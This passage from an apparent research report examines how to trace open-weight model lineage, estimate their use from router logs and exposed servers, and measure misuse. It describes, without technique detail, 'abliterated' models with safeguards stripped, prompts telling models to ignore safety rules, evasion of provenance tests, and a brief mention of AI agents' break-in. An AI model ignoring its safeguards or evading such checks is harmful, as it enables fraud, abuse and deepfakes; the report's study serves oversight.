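Two models a small distance apart are probably parent and child, but the distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first. To infer the order, Horwitz and colleagues calculated the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are extreme. They found that extreme weights become more common during broad initial training and less common during specialised fine-tuning. The model with the higher kurtosis is therefore more likely to be the parent when two neighbours belong to a family of fine-tunes. An algorithm then chooses the set of parent-to-child links that joins the whole family with the least total distance, with a penalty for links that contradict the kurtosis.

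They tested this on more than 500 models, mostly image classifiers that they had fine-tuned themselves. When every model in a group had gone through the same kind of fine-tuning, the method identified between 94% and 100% of links correctly, including which model came from which. In a deeper tree of 121 models, it got 79% right. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake. Quantising half of the models reduced accuracy by less than 1%, which is encouraging because repackagers often quantise models.

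However, Horwitz and colleagues gave the method the number of families and the kind of training each model had gone through. The method also assumes that each model has one parent, so it can't yet place Chloe's merge in a tree.

Zhu and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether two models were trained from separate random weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. Training would have produced an equivalent model if the same units had started in another order. Similar units in two models with separate starts would therefore share positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tune normally keeps its parent's order.

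The test has four steps:

1. Pair each unit in one model's layer with a similar unit in the same layer of the other model, using each unit once.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units.
3. Convert this into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least as high if the models were independent.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2-7B, which make 210 pairs. They knew from public documentation that 69 of the pairs were related, and the test detected all 69. In the comparisons with Llama 2 that they list in detail, the p-values for related models were below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of those models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta had used for Llama 2.

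Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version, which also works on models with different architectures. It has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 independent ones just as clearly. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

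Tests of this kind can check the origin of a model whose maker hasn't documented it. Zhu and colleagues compared the leaked weights of Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral, with those of Meta's Llama 2-70B and confirmed that Mistral had built Miqu on Llama. The p-value was again too small to represent, while two unrelated models of the same size had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. They could do this because they had the weights. When a company offers a model only through an app or an API, outsiders have to work from the model's answers.

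### Testing a model through its answers

A tester who can only send prompts cannot reliably tell whether one model came from another just by measuring how similarly they respond. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2 for programming, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models did.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, deal with this by adding a comparison group. They send the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of control models, and record only the next token each one produces. The test statistic is the share of prompts on which two models agree:

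μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / (number of prompts)

The test reports a link only if the suspect model agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, none larger than 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the reported links were real, and the test found 80–90% of the links that existed.

Nikolić and colleagues set the significance level at 5%, which limits the chance of finding extra similarity where there is none. This doesn't limit the rate of false accusations to 5%. Two medical models trained separately on the same textbooks could really be more similar to each other than to any control, and the test would then report a link that doesn't exist.

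Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, avoid this problem by using the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle their data, and a language model remembers what it saw late in training slightly better than what it saw early. A developer who has kept the order can take a sample of training passages and calculate

φ = ρ(log P(xᵢ), tᵢ)

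where P(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect model gives to passage i, tᵢ is the passage's position in training, and ρ is the rank correlation. An unrelated model should show no correlation, even if its developer trained it on exactly the same documents in another order.

The correlation is small even for true derivatives, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for models from the Pythia family and 5 million for those from the OLMo family. They tested more than 40 fine-tunes, and in all but six the p-value was at most about one in 100 million. They also found a probable error in the documentation of a popular research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped. Its name and documentation say it was trained on data without duplicates, but the model matched the order of the training data with duplicates.

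Pythia and OLMo are unusual because their training data and its order are public. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. For most current models, only the developer can run the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers publish the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result.

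A variant of their test requires only text that the suspect model wrote, not access to the model. The developer repeats the last part of training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original model unusually well. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001, though results varied widely. The method might one day help identify the model behind a social media account. But at that p-value, a search through a million unrelated accounts would produce about a thousand false matches. In tests on much smaller models, the method also stopped working after heavy fine-tuning.

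Zhang and colleagues test whether one model was copied from another by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. As with students in an exam, sharing many odd wrong answers is stronger evidence of copying than sharing easy right ones. From 3,000 exam questions, they select 40 that the source model consistently gets wrong, preferring those where it is confident and an unrelated model chooses a different answer. They put each question to the suspected copy four times with the options in different positions, and the score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source model's. In their example, Qwen-2.5-7B's chat version gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so on 10.

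Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would wrongly count as related, it found 87.8% of the related pairs, compared with 19.4% for the method of Nikolić and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from the format of the prompts. Many of the suspected copies received prompts in a chat format while the source models received plain text, and this changed the answers enough to hide the similarity. When all the models received plain text, Nikolić and colleagues' method was slightly better at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones, but Zhang and colleagues' method still found more related pairs at the 1% threshold. The comparison with mixed formats is more realistic, because a tester investigating a commercial chatbot usually can't control the format.

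Zhang and colleagues did not test against a company that knows the method and tries to evade it. They warn that the score should never be the only basis for an accusation.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | Weights of the whole family | Distance between weights; kurtosis for direction | 94–100% of links correct with one kind of fine-tuning, 79% in a deeper tree |
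| Zhu and colleagues | Weights of both models | Whether similar units are in the same positions | All 69 related pairs detected |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from controls | Share of identical next tokens | 90–95% of reported links real; 80–90% of real links found |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Ordered training data; answers or probabilities from the suspect | Correlation between training order and probability | p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes |
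| Zhang and colleagues | Token scores from the source; answers from the suspect | Shared unusual answers to 40 questions | 87.8% of related pairs found, with 1% false positives |

### Watermarks

All of these tests use traits that a model acquires in ordinary training, called fingerprints. A watermark is a signal that the developer adds on purpose. Some watermarks are added to the output by having the software that picks each word slightly favour a secret set of words. Anyone with the key can then check whether a text contains unusually many of them. A closed service can apply this to every answer, but people who run an open-weight model choose their own software and, as Casper and colleagues point out, can turn the watermarking off.

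Developers can also put a watermark in the weights, for example by training the model to give a peculiar reply to a secret prompt or by adding a faint pattern to the numbers themselves. The mark travels with the file but may not last. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which watermarks meant to identify a model's output could become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting some of the weights). These are common steps in reusing a model, so someone repackaging it may erase a mark without knowing it was there. Some patterns in the weights are harder to remove, but distillation remains a problem for them.

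Finding a watermark is therefore good evidence of a model's origin, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the model came from somewhere else. Watermarks also can't identify copies that people downloaded before the developer added one. Tse and colleagues point out that platforms and fact-checkers can't count on AI-generated text and images to carry a label, because people can remove labels built into open weights.

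A developer might instead prove how it trained a model. For example, cryptographic methods could show that the developer left out a certain kind of data, without revealing the data it did use. Casper and colleagues think these methods take too much computation for large models for now. They also require a developer who is willing to take part.

Few developers seem to be working on provenance methods, at least in public. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of 16 open-weight models or model families. Ten were among the most downloaded language models released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. The other six generate images or video, and earlier research had linked models of this kind to deepfakes. None of the documentation mentioned provenance methods as a safety measure. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a method without reporting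 it. A secret watermark could still help its developer, but outsiders couldn't check for it.

### Three million models

Hugging Face hosts about three million models. Comparing each of them with every other would take

3,000,000² / 2 ≈ 4.5 trillion comparisons

If a test wrongly linked one in a million pairs of unrelated models, comparing every pair among about 3 million models would produce about 4.5 million false links, and the average model would have three false relatives. Comparing each model with only 50 known base models would take 150 million comparisons and produce about 150 false links, few enough for people to check by hand.

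The black-box tests are far from that error rate. At Zhang and colleagues' 1% false-positive rate, comparing three million models with 50 bases would produce about 1.5 million false links. If two million of the models came from one of the 50, the test would find about 1.76 million of those links, so nearly half of all the links it reported would be false. Their study was also too small to demonstrate a rate of one in a million. It had 672 unrelated pairs, so a 1% rate amounts to about seven false links.

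False links are a much smaller problem when the tester has the weights. Zhu and colleagues' basic test gives exact p-values for models with the same architecture, if the training meets certain assumptions. A hub could require a p-value below one in a trillion, expect four or five false links among all 4.5 trillion pairs of models, and still catch fine-tunes like those of Llama 2. The test would miss distilled models, and comparing every pair would take an enormous amount of computing.

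Checking new uploads against a short list of base models is more manageable. Hugging Face gained about 2,500 models a day in the first seven months of 2026, so comparing each with 50 base models would take 125,000 comparisons a day. Zhang and colleagues' test takes 38 seconds per comparison on one graphics processor, so about 55 processors would be enough if the new models were similar in size to those in the study. The 1% error rate would still create more than 1,200 false links a day. An error rate of one in a million would create about one false link every eight days.

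Comparing a model with a list of 50 bases can show which family it belongs to, but not which member of that family its maker started from. If a fault entered through one popular fine-tune of Qwen, knowing that a model descends from Qwen doesn't show whether it has the fault. Qwen has more than 170,000 declared derivatives, or about 14 billion possible pairs, while Horwitz and colleagues reconstructed families of at most 121 models. A model whose base isn't on the list would appear unrelated to anything.

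A hub can run such tests on every file it hosts, and an investigator can prompt a public chatbot. But if a company fine-tunes a model and runs it only for its own staff, outsiders can't compare its weights or prompt it.

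## What partial records of inference show

Some use of open-weight models leaves a record that outsiders can see. Routers count tokens, inference providers announce their volumes, and security researchers scan the internet for servers whose owners left them open. Each record covers only some users.

The share of all use that a data source includes is its coverage. If the coverage is known, total use follows from one division:

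total use = observed use / coverage

Suppose a router handles 1 trillion tokens of open-weight inference a day. The world total is 2 trillion tokens a day if the router handles half of it, and 20 trillion if it handles 5%. An estimate of the total therefore has a tenfold range if the router's share is known only to be between 5% and 50%. A more accurate count or another year of data from the same router would not narrow that range.

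Changes over time have the same problem:

growth in observed use = growth in total use × growth in coverage

If the router's traffic grows sixfold in a year while its coverage doubles, total use has only tripled.

### A hundred trillion tokens

In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and three colleagues analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, focusing on the year to November 2025. All five work at OpenRouter or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They had metadata on billions of requests, such as the time, model, provider and number of tokens, but not the text.

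To find out what people used the models for, Aubakirova and colleagues relied on labels that OpenRouter produces separately. OpenRouter takes a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from customers who agree to share them in return for a discount. It runs up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt through a Google service that sorts text by topic, and drops any label with a confidence score below 0.5. Aubakirova and colleagues then merged the topics into broad categories. "Roleplay", for instance, combines role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue. Consistent labels exist only from May 2025.

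Open-weight models' share of all tokens rose to about a third by late 2025. Role-play made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming made up 15–20%. Among Chinese open-weight models, role-play made up only about 33%, less than the combined share of programming and technology. Closed models also handled a large share of all role-play tokens, about 42% that autumn, down from around 70% in May.

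The 52% is a share of tokens, not of people or conversations, and long chats use disproportionately many tokens because a chat program usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with every new message. If each message and its reply add 200 tokens, a 50-message story uses 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000 tokens, while fifty separate questions of the same length use 10,000. A few people who role-play at length can therefore use more tokens than a large number of people who each ask one question.

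The labels add further uncertainty. Programming prompts often exceed 20,000 tokens, so the 1,000 characters used for labelling are roughly 1% of the text. Aubakirova and colleagues also leave prompts that fit no category out of most of their analyses, so role-play probably makes up a smaller share of all use than of labelled use. The sample also excludes customers who turned down the discount to keep their prompts private.

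In their limitations section, Aubakirova and colleagues describe their OpenRouter data as a partial view from one platform that leaves out enterprise use, locally hosted models and companies' internal systems. Their introduction, however, calls the traffic a representative cross-section. They also inferred users' locations from billing addresses, which can give the wrong country when a company pays for staff in several.

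Their results also went out of date quickly. They wrote that open-weight models had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30% of tokens, but by June 2026 the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz put the open-weight share on OpenRouter at 69.1%.

Other routers have different customers and give different figures. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a router called AI Gateway. According to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, open-weight models handled 13% of its tokens in April 2026 and 56% in August, when they received only 14% of spending. The August figures imply that the average closed-model token cost nearly eight times as much as an open-weight one. Someone who measured use by spending would conclude that Vercel's customers still rely mainly on closed models.

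*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled logs from AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests to hosted open-weight models. Among the 16 model families shown for late 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together had 32% of requests, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had another 25%. On OpenRouter by then, no single model had more than a quarter of open-weight tokens. The comparison is rough because one figure counts requests and the other tokens. Li and colleagues warn against reading their shares as global market shares. They also note that a provider may quantise or alter a model and still sell it under the original name, so even a complete log might not show exactly what ran.

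### OpenRouter's share of the total

Published token volumes put a rough upper limit on the share of inference that OpenRouter covers. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) wrote in *State of AI*, the blog post that announced the study, that OpenRouter had just processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day for a week, while OpenAI's whole API averaged about 8.6 trillion a day. Fireworks, an inference provider that specialises in open-weight models and customised versions of them, was processing 10 trillion a day in late 2025, according to a Business Insider report repeated in Telecom Live's *As AI industry booms, Lin Qiao, CEO of $4 billion startup*.

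OpenAI and Fireworks together processed about 18.6 trillion tokens a day, compared with OpenRouter's 1 trillion. OpenRouter therefore covered less than about 5% of all inference, since the 18.6 trillion leaves out Google, Anthropic, ChatGPT and every self-hosted model. A third of OpenRouter's tokens came from open-weight models. If nearly all of Fireworks' 10 trillion did too, OpenRouter covered at most about 3% of open-weight inference.

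These ceilings are only as reliable as Fireworks' claims, which outsiders can't check and which don't fully agree. Fireworks (2026) said in a July press release that its daily volume had grown from 15 trillion tokens to more than 40 trillion since its last funding round. Telecom Live reports that it reached 15 trillion only in 2026. The starting dates may differ, or the company may have counted differently.

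The investment firm Activant Capital estimates that OpenRouter handles 5–10% of the world's AI tokens. It also cites Fireworks' claim that it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, about nine times OpenRouter's volume. These figures are unlikely to both be right, because together they would mean that Fireworks handles 45–90% of the world's AI tokens.

OpenRouter's weekly usage has since grown 23-fold, from 4.9 trillion tokens in early September 2025 to about 115 trillion a year later, according to 一色's reading of the company's public chart in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*. Some of this growth came from free models. In late August 2026, a free model from an undisclosed developer reportedly reached 17.5 trillion tokens a week within days of its release.

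Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* presents the weekly total, which was 172 trillion by October, as the number of tokens that AI models processed worldwide. But Fireworks alone would process 280 trillion a week at 40 trillion a day. The article's totals for Chinese and American models, 86.7 trillion and 19.0 trillion, leave 66 trillion unassigned, probably because they include only the highest-ranked models.

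| Date | Company | Tokens per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenRouter | More than 1 trillion | Aubakirova and Midha |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI's API | About 8.6 trillion | Aubakirova and Midha |
| Late 2025 | Fireworks | 10 trillion | Telecom Live |
| July 2026 | Fireworks | More than 40 trillion | Fireworks |
| Early September 2026 | OpenRouter | About 16 trillion | 一色 |
| Early October 2026 | OpenRouter | About 25 trillion | Global Times |

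In late 2025, Fireworks claimed about ten times OpenRouter's volume, but by September 2026 OpenRouter was handling around 40% of the volume Fireworks had claimed in July. OpenRouter's share of total use has therefore probably risen, which would mean that its 23-fold growth overstates the growth in total use.

Coverage of 3% also limits what the 2025 study can show about the purposes of open-weight use. Role-play made up 52% of the open-weight use it observed. If nobody outside OpenRouter used open-weight models for role-play, its share of all open-weight use would be 1.6% (3% × 52%). If everyone outside OpenRouter used them only for role-play, the share would be 98.6% (1.6% + 97%). The true share could be anywhere between the two.

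Neither extreme is believable, but any narrower range needs an assumption about the missing users. Fireworks names Uber and Shopify as customers, and companies like these presumably buy very few tokens for role-play. If none of Fireworks' tokens were role-play, role-play would make up less than 2% of the two services' combined open-weight tokens. But people who want adult stories have an obvious reason to run a model at home, where nobody else can read the stories.

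### Small models and Llama

Models with fewer than 15 billion weights lost share on OpenRouter during 2025. Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools, objected in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* to drawing conclusions from this. It argues that these models are designed to run on ordinary computers, so much of their use never reaches a paid service. It expects them to be common in private tasks such as translation and summarisation on a user's own device.

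Aubakirova and colleagues had made the same point, writing that total use of small models might have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell. Neither they nor Mozilla.ai have figures for local use, so the OpenRouter data can't establish a general decline, but the objection isn't evidence of growth either.

Download counts and inference records can give very different impressions of how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand counted 476 million downloads of Meta's Llama models by March 2026, but in the data they obtained from OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

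The figures from OpenRouter covered only each month's ten most used open models, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the list. If the tenth model had 3% of tokens in some month, four Llama models with 2% each would total 8% and still count as zero. OpenRouter's own study shows 3.96 trillion Llama tokens for the year to November 2025, behind only DeepSeek and Qwen, but it doesn't show how many came after the summer.

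A cumulative download count also can't fall, so it might reflect popularity that ended long ago. But Llama's count kept rising, from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million six months later. Automated tests could explain part of the increase. People who had installed and tested Llama on their own machines may also have had more reason to keep it than OpenRouter's customers, who can switch models by changing a name in their code.

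### Servers left open

Some self-hosted models are accidentally visible from the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but a common way of installing it with Docker, a tool for packaging software, makes it available to other machines, and many tutorials tell users to change a setting that does the same. Ollama has no built-in password check, so unless a firewall blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can list and use the models on such a server.

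SentinelLABS, the research team at the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys on *Silent Brothers*. The study found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while a persistent group of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations.

The total number of addresses found over a year is much larger than the number of servers open at any one time. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned almost daily for a year and found open servers at 152,137 internet addresses in total, but at only 13,254 on an average day. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. A server whose address changes also counts as a new one each time.

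Their daily figure is also too low because they checked only Ollama's default port, the numbered channel on which it normally receives requests. In an earlier scan of every port, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found more than 25% of exposed instances on other ports. If that share held throughout the year, the daily average would be at least 17,700. But an exposed instance may not work. Censys sent two short prompts to each of about 10,600 instances, and only about 1,500 responded to at least one.

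Llama models are common on these servers, although none are in OpenRouter's top ten. In the scans by Xu, Li and colleagues, four Llama versions made up 11% of model listings. The paper also gives a figure of 46% for a "llama" family, but this seems to include similarly designed models from other companies. SmolLM2-135M, a tiny model from Hugging Face, has no entry of its own among the families, even though it had enough listings to rank third.

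SmolLM2-135M was the most common single model, on roughly 6,400 servers a day by January 2026, about 40% of the total. It is so small that many of those installations may be tests, or decoys that security researchers set up to attract hackers. A scan like this one lists the models on a server but doesn't show whether anybody runs them.

### From visible prompts to the whole population

SentinelLABS and Censys also looked for signs of harmful purposes in system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. A Reuters article carried by Newsmax reports that they could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the language models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, such as fraud, hacking or harassment.

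The formula used above for role-play gives the range for all the models they observed, counting the readable quarter as the coverage:

- If none of the hidden prompts are harmful, the share is 0.25 × 0.075 = 1.9%.
- If all of them are, it is 1.9% + 75% = 76.9%.

The 7.5% figure applies to the whole population only if hidden prompts resemble visible ones, and there is reason to doubt that. An app can send its system prompt with each request instead of storing it on the server, so a scanner wouldn't see it. Businesses build apps this way, and fraudsters can too.

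The percentages are shares of language models, while 175,108 is the number of hosts, and a host had three or four models on average. So 1.9% of 175,108, or about 3,300, is not an estimate of the number of hosts with a harmful prompt. The share of hosts with one could be as high as about 7.5% if every harmful prompt were on a different host, or far below 1.9% if the prompts were concentrated on the few hosts with 20 or more models.

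SentinelLABS found 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, with standard "uncensored" prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. It calls this a lower bound because it could count only the prompts it could read. Neither figure measures misuse, since a novelist may want an uncensored model, and someone can ask for a phishing email on a server with no system prompt.

### Why open servers differ from private ones

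A larger scan would not make the sample representative, because it would still find only servers that someone has exposed to the internet, by mistake or on purpose, and most users don't do that. It would miss a hobbyist who keeps Ollama's default settings on a laptop, a hospital that runs a model behind a firewall, and people who use another local runtime that isn't open to the internet.

The servers that scanners do find also seem poorly maintained. Xu, Li and colleagues followed addresses that were running versions of Ollama without fixes for five known security flaws. By the end of the study, 0.4–2.9% had upgraded, depending on the flaw, and 30–65% had disappeared. A company with a security team would probably do better, so an estimate based on exposed servers could overstate how careless people who self-host are in general.

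Even complete logs from an exposed server might not show what its owner does with it. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can use these machines to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. The logs would mix the owner's requests with the attackers', which could make private use look more harmful than it is. Scanners would also miss criminals who secure their own servers, which would make private use look less harmful.

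The two scans agree that around 30% of exposed servers are in China and around 20% in the United States. This makes the geography of exposed servers fairly certain, but we can infer little about private ones from it, since both scans miss the same machines. The results on home use are less clear. In one classification, SentinelLABS puts 56% of hosts on telecom networks, which include home connections, but in another it puts only 32% on telecom and residential networks. Xu, Li and colleagues could classify fewer than half of their addresses by name, and 57% of the ones they could classify belonged to cloud and hosting companies.

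### Telemetry and surveys

Software can report its use from the machine it runs on, which is called telemetry. Ollama may collect request counts, which could show how often people run local models through it, but not why.

In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, Mozilla.ai promotes a more detailed way to record usage. A developer who sends requests through its any-llm software can view usage records on a central platform, even when the model runs entirely on a laptop. The platform covers only people who choose to use it, and they are likely to differ from those who refuse telemetry, because privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model locally.

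Researchers can survey some of these people about which models they run, how often and for what. But respondents may not know which model is inside an app, and someone using a model for fraud is unlikely to say so. Low response rates also leave wide bounds on the estimates. If 20% of the people invited reply, and 30% of those run a local model, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. Surveys also usually count people or companies, so a firm that sends ten prompts a month has the same weight as one that sends ten million.

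The widely repeated figure that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese open models comes from an investor's remark, not a survey. In August 2025, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said of entrepreneurs who pitch to the firm, "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model." Others then repeated his impression of those companies as a statistic about start-ups across the country.

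The remark also leaves unclear whether "they" meant all of those companies or only the ones building on open models. If a quarter of the companies used open models, and 80% of that quarter chose Chinese ones, 20% of all the companies would be using a Chinese open model, rather than 80%.

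## From a harmful model to a harm

Download and token counts include harmless and harmful use alike. Discussions of misuse therefore often start from another number, the count of models that will answer any request. Such a model hurts nobody until someone gets a copy, tries to do harm with it, and succeeds. That makes four separate quantities:

1. Harmful variants available: altered models that people can find and download.
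2. Copies obtained: how often people download those variants or pass them on.
3. Attempts at misuse: how often someone uses a copy to try to cause harm.
4. Harms done: what happens to victims as a result.

A model's download count is a poor guide to how much harm it causes. Ten thousand hobbyists, for example, may download a model to write horror stories and harm nobody.

### Models that no longer refuse

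Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but thousands of the derivatives on Hugging Face no longer refuse them. Models altered by one popular method are usually labelled "abliterated". WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. By October, CBS News found more than 8,000 by searching for "abliterated". The NPR story also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models outnumber those altered by other methods.

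Two academic censuses used broader definitions. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for text models whose names, tags or descriptions contained any of 18 terms, such as "uncensored", and found 8,608 repositories. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, wanted to find altered models that carry no such label. They mapped how 17,104 models were related to one another and to their training datasets. A program used these relationships, and about 1,200 models already known to be uncensored, to infer the status of the rest. It classified 11,598 as uncensored. The researchers checked a random sample of 84 of those and confirmed that all of them were uncensored.

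| Count | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| About 600, then over 6,000 (WXXI News) | 2024, then May 2026 | Models altered by one method |
| Over 8,000 (CBS News) | October 2026 | Search results for that method's label |
| 8,608 (Sokhansanj) | September 2025 | Text models matching any of 18 search terms |
| 11,598 (Lin and colleagues) | Published August 2025 | Text models without proper safeguards, whether or not they ever had any |

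The older counts are larger because their definitions are broader. One of Sokhansanj's search terms is "roleplay", which also picks up models for ordinary storytelling games. Lin and colleagues' most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a general-purpose model that never had moderation to remove. Repackaging also adds to the totals. A single account hosted 1,593 of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories, and accounts like this one seem to specialise in converting models to run on home computers.

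The number of abliterated models has risen tenfold, but the danger may not have grown in proportion. Software can now remove a model's safeguards automatically, sometimes within minutes. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. If that is right, the number now rises mainly because developers release more models and people upload more versions of each. An offender needs only one version that works, and a census would miss any that offenders make themselves and don't upload.

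The labels seem mostly accurate. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied, at least in part, with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, describes a pilot benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism that found almost no safeguards on abliterated models. NCITE (2026) gave a live demonstration of such models' harmful output at a workshop for Congress. But Sokhansanj's test measured whether a model would answer, not whether the answer was correct, and bomb-making instructions from a model that complies may not work.

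### From downloads to attempts

The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads, not counting 837 repositories for which Hugging Face gave no figure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an unaltered model, had 38.4 million by itself. Models from five accounts made up 60.6% of the downloads of altered models. These figures have the usual faults of download counts.

In October 2025, Sokhansanj found that only one of the 529 models available through the router OpenRouter was uncensored. OpenRouter's token data therefore covers hardly any use of models with their safeguards removed.

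People have many reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. The NPR story mentions security researchers, and police who might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. CBS News reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack. Other users want pornography, and several have said on X that they used abliterated models to make it.

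Evidence of attempts at serious crime is mostly anecdotal. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. The chat-room claim may be a boast, and the forum exchange doesn't show whether anyone made such a call.

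Lin and colleagues traced some uncensored models to products that used them. They collected 188 web applications from seven directories of AI tools and identified 543 models behind these applications. Fifty-two of the applications used uncensored open-weight models. The researchers also found 229 such programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums. The products offered erotic role-play, unrestricted chat and, in some cases, help with hacking or malicious code.

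The 52 applications drew on 98 models, fewer than 1% of the 11,598 in the census. Few uncensored models may reach a public service, but the search could also easily have missed the worst services, because those for criminals may not advertise in a directory of AI tools. The number of applications also does not show how many victims there are, because an erotic chatbot for adults may harm nobody, while some of the services that Lin and colleagues found involved the sexual abuse of children.

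### Deepfake models of real people

Altered image models can have a more specific purpose than altered text models, because many exist to depict one particular person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt's *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) studied them on Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub popular with people who make image generators. Uploaders on Civitai can tag a model "Celebrity" if it produces pictures of a real person. By December 2024, 34,439 models had the tag, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. About 80% of the tagged models were adapters. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

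Uploading was concentrated here as well. Of the 2,804 users who had shared such a model, about half had shared only one, while a single user had shared 975.

Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled a separate sample of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image models, to find out who they depicted. The sample left out models that few people had downloaded. About 2,080 of the variants targeted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. That percentage doesn't cover the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", most of which have no gender tag, but 97 of the 100 most downloaded models in that larger set also depict women.

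A model's purpose is harder to establish than its subject. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and 0.2% were tagged "nude". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags even when they were accurate. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images. They write that the hubs' data can't show how many intimate images people have made without the subject's consent, and that such figures are unlikely to exist elsewhere because people run the models on their own machines.

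Without that information, 14.9 million downloads could mean very different amounts of abuse. If one download in 100 led to one intimate image, people would have made 149,000 of them. If one in ten led to 50 images, they would have made 74.5 million, or 500 times as many. The damage also depends on what people do with the images. Making one violates the person it shows, but the consequences are usually far worse if the maker sends it to her family or employer.

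### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has legal permission to view and assess sexual images of children, so it can count some of the harmful output directly. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse material in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, an increase of more than 26,000%. The charity's news item *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports instead, which rose from 193 to 491. The two growth rates don't conflict, because one report can contain many images and realistic AI video became common only in 2025.

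The foundation calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. It relies on several kinds of evidence:

- On dark-web forums, offenders advise one another to avoid cloud services, where a company might keep data and trace them. Some forums ban members who use such services.
- Offenders share altered models. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 of them.
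- An image file sometimes contains metadata that names the model, software and adapters behind it, although offenders can remove this.

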